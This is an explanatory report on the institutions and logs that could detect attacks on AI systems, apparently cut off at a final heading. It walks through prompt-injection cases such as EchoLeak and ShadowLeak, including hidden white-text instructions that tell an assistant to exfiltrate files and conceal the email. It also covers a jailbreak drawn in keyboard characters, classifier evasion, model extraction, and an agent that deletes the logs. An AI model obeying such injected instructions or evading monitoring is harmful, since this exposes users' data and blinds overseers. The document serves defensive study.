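# Who watches for adversarial attacks on AI systems: responsibilities and institutions

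## What an attack on an AI system is and who could be watching for it

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to copy the system, make it misbehave or make it leak information. The attacker works through the system's inputs, training data or outputs, and does not need to break into any computer. Typing a question, putting up a web page or sending an email can be enough, because an AI model learns its behaviour from data and then acts on the text, images or sound it receives.

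Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out its vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose guidance on the subject is voluntary for companies. They trace the field to well before chatbots. In 2004 researchers showed how to slip junk mail past statistical spam filters, and in 2006 others corrupted the data a program used to learn to recognise computer worms. More than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

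That taxonomy, from March 2025, is still the latest final edition, and its definitions stand until NIST finishes the next one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft of the next edition, came out on 9 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's bulletin announcing it (NIST, 2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents, meaning software that lets a model take actions such as browsing the web or running code, and has a new index for these attacks. The draft also replaces "AI" throughout with "SI", for "super intelligence", a term several US agencies adopted in 2026. Apart from that change, the abstracts of the two editions are almost identical.

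### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Attackers who know the inside of a model can calculate which tiny changes to a picture push the model's answer furthest towards the one they want. Attackers who can only send queries find such changes by trial and error, typically in fewer than a thousand attempts. Real cases tend to be cruder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake web pages that collect passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred these images without calculating anything. ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check people claiming unemployment benefit, found more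 than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The first documented case outside a laboratory was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 its users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Tay's corruption was obvious, but a backdoor is harder to notice because the poisoned model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular phrase. Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, collect much of their training text from the open web. A dataset may be just a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

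In model extraction, an attacker queries a model many times to copy its abilities or contents. Carlini and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy cites, used this method to recover one layer of weights from commercial language models, along with the models' undisclosed internal width. The taxonomy also reports that extracting a whole model exactly is impossible, so attackers aim for a different model that performs about as well. They can then study the copy at leisure to prepare other attacks on the original.

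In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks where the instructions end. In one demonstration, injected text made a model send out a user's uploaded files by requesting a web address that the attacker controlled, with the sensitive data written into the request. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that the user types, but writers often omit "indirect".

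A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In one case, a chatbot refused requests containing a forbidden word but supplied the harmful information when researchers drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The model had learned to read such pictures, but its safety training had not covered them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, which affects who has a reason to report the attack.

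### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI that attacks

People also use "AI security" for matters that have little to do with these five attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It uses the term to cover the protection of AI systems from poisoning and theft, attackers' use of AI against other targets, and AI agents that attack the infrastructure they run on. Among its top ten priorities, sharing threat information and incident reports ranks second, after a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Research into AI that writes more secure code, which protects software in general, ranks fifth. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could gain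 from the recommendations. Still, this mixture of subjects is typical, and the paper calls for harmonised terminology.

In an attack carried out with AI, a criminal uses a model against an ordinary target, for example to write malicious code or look for holes in a company's network. This overlaps with attacks on AI systems when the criminal first has to jailbreak the model, because the jailbreak is itself an attack on the AI system.

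AI systems that break into other systems without being directed to are a separate case, because there is no attacker. The most careful definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them. In a footnote, the agencies add that actions resulting from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target.

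This distinction matters when somebody has an attack to report. Suppose that an insurer uses an AI assistant to sort its email, and a message with hidden instructions makes the assistant forward customers' files to a stranger. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to notify the government of control incidents, but their definition excludes this case because an adversary gave the order. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported that NIST also asked the public in August 2026 how to modernise its National Vulnerability Database for the age of AI. That request concerned vulnerability research that people carry out with AI, whereas in the insurer's case the AI was the target.

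The insurer's case does fit an existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote from US law and earlier NIST guidance and which never mentions AI. It covers any event that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. A jailbreak fits less well, because a user who talks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions may not endanger any information. The event would then count, if at all, under the definition's closing words about violations of acceptable use policies. So a body that "does AI security" may have no one to handle the insurer's case, and it is worth checking whether the AI system is the target in the cases it takes.

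### The parties

Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative AI, which produces text or images, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. The insurer's assistant is an example of this.

The developer trains and supplies the model. It may keep the model on servers it controls and sell access, or it may publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor it. The cloud host owns the computers the model runs on. The host may be the developer or a separate company that offers models from several developers.

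The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. It writes the assistant's standing instructions and decides which mailboxes and files the assistant can open, which determines how much damage a successful attack can do. The users are the insurer's employees, who may be the first to notice something odd but not realise it was an attack.

Outside researchers, including academics, staff of security firms and hobbyists, probe systems for weaknesses, and much of what is known about prompt injection and jailbreaks comes from them. A researcher who finds a weakness that affects many companies may report it to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes the report to everyone who has to act on it. Governments test models, issue advice, collect reports and, in some places, impose legal duties.

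Each of these parties has a different part of the record, and none has all of it. They also have not settled who should do what. In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed how to manage AI incidents at a NIST workshop that covered attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The bulletin on the resulting report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as one of the issues that still need clarifying.

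### What conventional security has to offer

Organisations have watched for attacks on ordinary software for decades, and most proposals for AI start from the arrangements they built.

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's logs and alerts, and that responds to attacks. Its analysts look for signs such as a login from an unlikely country or a file that matches known malicious code. The centre usually reports to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the organisation's security.

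The incident response team takes over once an attack is serious enough. Its members shut the attacker out, preserve the evidence, work out what happened and get the systems running again. Large organisations have their own team, and smaller ones often hire one when they need it.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that software makers, their customers and the people who write scanning tools can be sure they mean the same one. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds further detail to the entries. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and they propose four structural changes to rebuild the system.

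An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership organisation through which firms in one sector, such as banking, warn each other about attacks. A bank that has fought off an intruder can tell the others what to look for.

These institutions handle an ordinary software flaw in sequence. A researcher finds a flaw in a web server, the maker writes a patch, and the flaw gets a CVE identifier. Security teams look up which of their machines run the affected version, and the ISAC warns its members that criminals are exploiting the flaw. Users then install the patch, which fixes the flaw on every machine that has it.

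### Why AI fits these arrangements badly

Unlike the web server's flaw, the weakness in the chatbot that fell for a picture made of keyboard characters can't be traced to particular lines of code. It is statistical and spread over a vast number of learned parameters. Because many systems' output is partly random, the same prompt may fail several times and then succeed. Vassilev and colleagues note that an organisation can often audit open-source code for vulnerabilities but may be unable to audit a model's parameters in the same way. Anyone filing a report has to decide what exactly the vulnerability is and how often an attack must work before it counts.

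A weakness may also affect more than one product. Models that learn similar tasks often make similar mistakes, so an attack on one tends to work on others. Researchers have used open-weight models, whose internals they can examine, to compute strings of text that defeat refusals, and have found that the same strings work on closed commercial models. A shared weakness like this fits awkwardly in a list organized by product and version, and a report to one developer doesn't inform the others.

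Patching is the security practice that fits AI systems worst. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Both attacks work because the system mixes data with instructions. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the two to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channels for them. A developer can train the model on known attacks, which makes those attacks harder but usually makes the model less accurate and doesn't guarantee protection against the next variant. Such defences have a poor record. One group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences against adversarial examples, and an earlier pair got past ten methods for detecting them. Some backdoors have survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

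Detection has its own limit, which is more awkward for a security operations centre. Tramèr, a computer scientist whose result the taxonomy cites, proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, a problem nobody has solved. The result is about detection in general, and analysts can still catch clumsy attacks, which evidence from the phishing detector suggests are common. But a team cannot solve the problem just by buying a detector.

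In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics. The agency concluded that AI security should move to continuous monitoring and updating. For the insurer, that means someone has to keep watching the assistant for as long as it reads email.

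## What each party can see of an attack

People can watch for an attack only if it leaves a record they can open. Whoever assigns the work therefore needs to know what trace each kind of attack leaves, which log contains it, and who holds that log. However, Microsoft (2026) warns in guidance on detecting the abuse of AI tools that subtle differences in phrasing can manipulate a model "while leaving no obvious trace".

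### One email, four views

Suppose an employee of the insurer asks the AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, reads like an ordinary question about a claim. It also contains an instruction, written in white text on a white background, to find the file on a pending legal settlement and send it to an outside address. The assistant sends the file and gives the employee a normal summary of the inbox.

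Several systems could have recorded part of this attack. The insurer's mail server logs the message's arrival. The assistant's software fetches the message, joins it to the employee's request and the assistant's standing instructions, and passes the combined text to the model. The model's reply contains a command to send the file. A program then carries out the command by emailing the file or by requesting a web address that contains the file's data.

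The model's developer sees more of the text than any other party, provided that it runs the model on its own servers. It receives both the hidden instructions and the command they led to. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. But the developer knows little about the insurer, so it can't tell whether the outside address belongs to the insurer's own lawyers or whether the file is confidential. The white-on-white formatting, which would look suspicious to a person, may also have been lost by the time the text reaches the model.

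A cloud host that is separate from the developer can see which customer ran the model, when and how heavily. Whether it also keeps the prompts depends on the service and the customer's settings. Microsoft, which hosts models on its Azure cloud, published a playbook in June 2026 for investigating incidents on its AI services. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, the Azure alerts cover jailbreak attempts that a content filter has detected or blocked, and model responses that contain credentials such as passwords. A settlement file containing no credentials would not trigger the second alert, so the host would depend on the filter to recognise the hidden instructions.

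The insurer's security team has context that the developer lacks, but often doesn't have the text of prompts and answers. If the assistant is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the audit log records which employee used it, when, in which application, and which files and emails it opened to produce its answer. Microsoft's documentation also lists a true-or-false field for a prompt injection detected in an opened item, and another for a jailbreak attempt in the user's prompt. Microsoft calls these records "metadata-first", meaning that they describe the interaction without reproducing it, so investigators have to get the full text from other Microsoft products. The records are still an improvement on 2020, when Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues called machine-learning environments "illegible" to security analysts.

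With such a log, the team could find out that Copilot had opened a stranger's email and the settlement file in the same interaction. That is a strong clue, but Copilot had permission to open both, so the team would need a reason to look. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar problem with a purchasing agent. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's tools can change contracts and approve payments. The audit log attributes these actions to a trusted agent, so they look legitimate and the company notices late.

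The employee sees the summary and perhaps nothing else. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a real vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. The malicious email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The theft would have looked to the victim like a broken link or image.

EchoLeak also showed that an attack can be hard for the security team to see. Microsoft had a classifier for detecting injected instructions, but the researchers phrased their email as a normal business request and the classifier missed it. An audit field recording the classifier's verdict would presumably have read "false". The employee's own Copilot window sent the data out in a request from the insurer's side. That request went to a Microsoft Teams address that the security settings allowed, so an analyst scanning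 the network log would have seen traffic to a trusted supplier.

In another case, the company's network log would have contained no trace of the attack. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on a ChatGPT agent with access to a company's Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there directly to the attacker. SecurityWeek contrasts this with EchoLeak, which worked through the user's software. Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, says the leak is "nearly impossible to detect". That claim applies to the affected company and its network boundary. The malicious email would still have been in the employee's mailbox, and OpenAI could have recorded the web request that carried the data.

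Both cases were researchers' demonstrations, and Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the flaws. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack. But the two cases show the insurer's difficulty. Whether its security team has any chance of seeing the file leave depends on the route the file takes, and the insurer may not know which route its assistant would use.

### Traces of the other attacks

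A jailbreak is easier to find, because the attacker has to type a request and receive the forbidden answer. Both are in the conversation, which the developer may store, as may the deployer if the chatbot is another company's product. But nobody complains, because the user is the attacker. Microsoft's audit field for jailbreaks is attached to the prompt, so it indicates an attempt but not whether the attempt succeeded. According to TechInformed, the playbook treats even the attempt as unconfirmed until someone checks it.

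Whoever runs a model holds the records of the adversarial examples that fool it. A face-recognition service has the submitted picture and the system's answer, unless it deletes pictures after each check to protect people's privacy. A wrong match looks like a correct one until something else exposes the fraud. Attackers who work by trial and error leave more evidence, because they submit hundreds of nearly identical pictures, while those who work out the alteration on a copy of the model may need to submit only one.

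In model extraction, any single query may look innocent. The evidence is in the usage records of the company that serves the model, which show how many queries an account sends, how widely they range and who pays for them. The insurer would notice only if the attacker used an access key stolen from it, and then perhaps first from the bill. Once the attacker has a copy of the model, the original developer has no records of how it is used.

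The main evidence of data poisoning is in the training data and the developer's records of where each piece came from. Suppose an attacker puts up a poisoned web page in January, the developer collects it in February, and a model trained on it goes on sale in the autumn. By then the attacker may have restored the page, and the developer's dated copy may be the only evidence left. The insurer's logs would contain the requests that set off the backdoor, but the trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and an analyst who doesn't know the phrase can't search for it. If the insurer had trained the model further on its own claims letters, the insurer would hold the relevant data.

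### Where the records run out

If the insurer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer receives no prompts, no answers and no count of either. If the insurer runs the model on rented machines, the cloud host can measure the computing load but does not automatically see the conversations. In either case, the insurer can keep a complete record, but it has to build the logging itself and cannot compare attacks on its system with attacks on other organizations that use the model. An attacker can also run the model privately, practise where nobody else can see for as long as necessary, and send only the finished attack to a monitored system.

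Customers can also ask a developer not to keep their prompts. OpenAI offers approved customers "zero data retention", which excludes their content from its abuse-monitoring logs. A developer can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives. But without stored text, it can't reread old requests after learning of a new attack, or easily connect requests that look harmless individually.

The leading developers have taken different positions on data retention for their most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, designed to find patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining the data. The system would send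 OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* said the company planned to begin introducing the system in September, along with a technical white paper. The safety signal might alert OpenAI to an attack on the insurer, but the insurer would probably have to supply the text needed to understand it.

How long a company keeps its records matters because news of a weakness often arrives late. Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately in January 2025, Microsoft deployed its fix in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. A company with a 30-day log could then have checked for an attack only as far back as 12 May, missing most of the period when the flaw was open. A 180-day log would have reached back to mid-December. Microsoft keeps audit records of other suppliers' AI applications for 180 days, but only for customers who switch on this logging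 and pay per record.

Some AI use never enters the company's logs because the security team doesn't know about it. Microsoft's guidance describes a finance analyst who uses an unapproved AI tool to summarise a news article. An attacker has added an instruction to the end of the article's link, after a "#" sign. Browsers don't send that part of a link to the website, so the website's owner has no record of it. But the tool includes the whole link in its prompt, and the model follows the instruction to make the summary highly negative. The analyst has done nothing unusual and no data has left the company. Only the tool's supplier has the full prompt, and the security team may first have to discover that the tool is in use.

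An attacker can also spread an attack across many accounts or several developers' models. A thousand accounts that each send a modest number of queries may extract as much from a model as one account that sends an alarming number. The developer can look for links between the accounts, such as shared payment details or similar wording, if it has kept enough data to compare. It can't do this when the attacker uses several developers' models, because each developer sees only its own part of the traffic. For example, a jailbreaker might get one component of a dangerous procedure from each of three developers' chatbots and combine them elsewhere.

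Agents make attacks harder to see, even for a company that logs everything it can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the logs are huge, repetitive and loosely structured, and that an agent may start other agents or use tools outside the system's monitoring boundary. They give a hypothetical example in which an employee asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". Because the agent has permission to change files anywhere, it installs the patch and also deletes the logs, which removes the evidence. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs.

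### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a party with complete records would have to find the attacks among a much larger number of ordinary requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary requests.

The detector finds 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts receive about 10,100 alerts a day, and only about 1% of them are real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes roughly 840 hours a day, or about 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

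A detector that caught every attack would barely help, since it would add only one real alert. The number of false alarms matters far more. If the detector flagged 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%, the total would drop to about 1,100 alerts and 92 hours. But it would usually miss more attacks, because a setting that lets through odd-looking harmless requests also lets through attacks that resemble them.

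Automated triage is another way to cut the load. A second program, which may itself be a language model, examines each alert and passes on only those that seem worth a person's time. Suppose that it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real attacks:

| Per day | Detector alone | Detector and triage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts that people check | about 10,100 | about 590 |
| Real attacks among them | 99 | 89 |
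| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 15% |
| Staff hours | about 840 | about 49 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 11 |

The workload falls by 94%, while the number of missed attacks rises from one a day to eleven. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which attacks are missed, and those are unlikely to be random. Both programs may classify an email written to look like routine business, as in EchoLeak, as harmless for the same reason. If the triage program is a language model, an attacker can also include instructions for it in the text it reads.

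Analysts can check some of the dismissed alerts for real attacks that the program missed. With these figures, a random 1% sample would contain about 95 alerts a day and take eight hours to review, but it would include a real attack only about once every ten days. Triage could therefore fail seriously for a while before anyone noticed.

A single company doesn't have the same staffing problem. If the insurer's assistant reads 20,000 emails a day, the same detector produces about 20 false alarms, which one person can check in under two hours. But if a real attack arrives once a month, only about one alert in 600 is genuine, so the analyst may work for weeks without seeing an attack.

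Combining signals helps more than examining each alert alone. A flagged email deserves more attention if the assistant opened a confidential file in the same interaction and then contacted an unfamiliar address. Microsoft's playbook, as TechInformed describes it, applies this approach to stolen credentials by having investigators look for an alert about exposed credentials followed within an hour by someone listing access keys. Unusual activity alone is weaker evidence. The playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as worth checking, but heavy users and automated processes can also reach that number.

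### Preventing the attack or containing it

This monitoring would matter less if developers could make models ignore hidden instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber security, doubts that they ever fully will. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that a language model, unlike a database, has no separate channel for data. Training the model to prioritise certain instructions or marking outside text as data therefore makes an attack harder, but does not create a boundary between data and instructions.

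David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Filters for known phrases don't solve this, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Judging from how current models work, he says there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

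In its later advice, the NCSC also assumes that some attacks will succeed. Its May 2026 guidance, written with the Australian Signals Directorate and others, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the insurer should never have given its assistant access to the settlement file. In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. Higher-risk agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, and organisations should be able to halt them immediately. The centre is still working on the formal guidance that will replace this advice.

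Researchers who work on system design accept that a model can be fooled but expect to limit the consequences. David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. He also likes a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes material from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't open the insurer's settlement file, so an assistant can't open it while reading the stranger's email, even if it obeys instructions hidden there.

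The NCSC and the designers disagree less than this suggests, since David C himself recommends fixed, non-AI limits on what a system can do. It is still unclear how useful an assistant can be under such limits. The insurer wants its assistant to read a claimant's email and consult the claimant's file in one go, which the rule would forbid unless the claimant could see that file too. Reddy and Gujral mention a similar drawback with Copilot. Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some cases, but it may then miss relevant information.

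Defenses built into a system's design can also have flaws. EchoLeak evaded the classifier, and it also got past a fixed list of permitted web addresses because one permitted Microsoft service would fetch pages from anywhere. Still, engineers can fix such a flaw as they would any other software flaw. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install.

Fixed limits would also improve monitoring. If the assistant is not allowed to send files to outside addresses, a blocked attempt is a much clearer signal than an oddly phrased email, because ordinary summaries should rarely cause one. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs, and responding to failed tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so these failures may reveal the attack early. In Radware's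 tests, the simplest version of ShadowLeak worked only about half the time. But that agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the insurer would have needed OpenAI's records to learn of any failed calls.

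## Monitoring inside the companies that build AI models

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, only its staff can compare what happens across all its customers. Large developers need people for four jobs. A red team attacks each model before release, and a safeguards team watches how people use it afterwards. Threat intelligence analysts investigate particular attackers. Corporate security protects the company's own computers and the files on them, including the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

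### Who watches what

A red team tests a model before its public release, so it sees only the attacks that its members and any outside testers think of. Developers report the results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The model could still be vulnerable to milder jailbreaks, or to serious ones that nobody has tried.

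The safeguards team relies on classifiers, programs that score exchanges for signs of misuse. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. A classifier can block an exchange without waiting for an analyst to check it, but its mistakes disrupt customers' work. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work. It reports fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. The definition of misuse also changes between models. Fable 5.1 keeps Fable 5's rules, except that Anthropic lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source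 code.

Threat intelligence analysts start from a suspected attacker rather than a single exchange. They look for linked accounts and try to find out who is behind them.

Corporate security most resembles the security operations centre of an ordinary company. Its logs show who logged in and who copied which file. They are little help against model extraction, because the attacker never accesses the files.

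The other large developers do similar work. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish reports on attackers who misuse AI, and Microsoft has had a dedicated AI red team since 2018. Meta has released many of its Llama models with open weights, so it cannot monitor the traffic when other organisations run them.

It is harder to learn from such publications who is responsible for what. When Anthropic described a large extraction case in February 2026, it wrote "we" throughout and did not say which team noticed the attackers or who could close their accounts. Responsibility for data poisoning is hard to assign under any division of labour, because the poisoned data arrives with the training data, before the red team has a model to test or the safeguards team has any traffic to watch.

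### One alert, step by step

Suppose the insurer's assistant runs on a developer's servers and reads the email with the hidden instruction to send out the settlement file. A classifier examines the combined text and gives it a high score because a command to send a file appears in the middle of a stranger's message. The developer could have set the system to block the exchange at once, but has set it to let the exchange through and flag it.

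A human reviewer then reads the stored text. The reviewer can't tell whether the outside address belongs to the insurer's lawyers, but can search for the same wording in other customers' traffic. If the paragraph appears in emails to forty unrelated companies, it is very unlikely to be a genuine request about one settlement. The search fails if those companies have asked the developer not to keep their prompts.

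The next step is to act against the account. In a jailbreak, the account belongs to the attacker, so the developer can simply restrict or close it, at least in principle. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim. Closing it would stop the insurer's work but not the attacker, who can send emails without having an account with the developer. The insurer instead needs a warning, quickly enough to find out which files have left its systems.

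The developer also has to decide what to fix. Engineers can add the attack email's wording to a filter within hours, but the attacker can rephrase it. Retraining the classifier on many variants takes longer but catches more versions of the attack. Training the model itself to resist the attack may have to wait for the next version. None of these fixes stops the attack completely, but the red team can keep the email as a test for every later model.

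Developers publish an account of an attack last, if they publish one at all. A detailed account helps other companies recognise the attack, but it also shows the attacker how it was detected. A developer may therefore describe the method and leave out the signals that its classifiers use. Sometimes the process starts when an outside researcher reports the weakness, perhaps for a reward under a bug bounty.

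### How much the tests leave for monitoring

The number of such alerts a developer must handle depends partly on how often its models obey hidden instructions. Developers measure this before release, usually as the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Anthropic's system card for two later models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

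A low rate can be misleading if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With illustrative rates, the results are:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
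| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. The formula can overstate the danger from a careless attacker, since resending a failed email may achieve nothing, and understate the danger from one who studies each failure and improves the next attempt. An attacker can also target many victims. At a 1% success rate, one email to each of 1,000 companies would succeed against about ten of them.

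A success rate therefore means little unless readers know whether the testers attacked the model alone or with its classifiers, how many attempts they made, and whether they could adapt to failures. The software around the model matters too, so a rate measured in a coding tool may be a poor guide to an assistant that reads strangers' emails. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said at a conference in October that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent. She also said that testing complete agents is still expensive.

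Even when few attacks succeed, the safeguards team still has to find the ones that do. If a service receives 100 injection attempts a day and 1% succeed, about one customer a day is successfully attacked, and the team has to find that attack among millions of ordinary requests.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

A developer can detect extraction by comparing accounts. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude to improve their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

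Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in *Fortune*, placed it in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic says the three companies broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

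| Accused company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
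| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools | request data, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer, and the content of a single request would not look unusual either. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, and thousands of customers might reasonably write something similar. The campaigns were exposed because such prompts were repeated tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would be useful for training a model to reason.

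Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Because the campaign was still running, Anthropic could see MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers for extraction patterns and tools to spot accounts that act together. It tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It also gave technical details to other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and began work on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training a rival without making them worse for legitimate customers. This last aim looks difficult, because rivals and customers both want clear, correct answers.

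The attribution rests on several kinds of evidence, and Anthropic says industry partners in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms. But readers can't check the attribution, because the company published neither the underlying records nor the partners' names. Its account includes no reply from any of the three accused companies. It also gives no start dates, so outsiders can't work out how long the campaigns ran before Anthropic detected them. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, since the accused are competitors and it used the case to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported.

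### Guarding the weights

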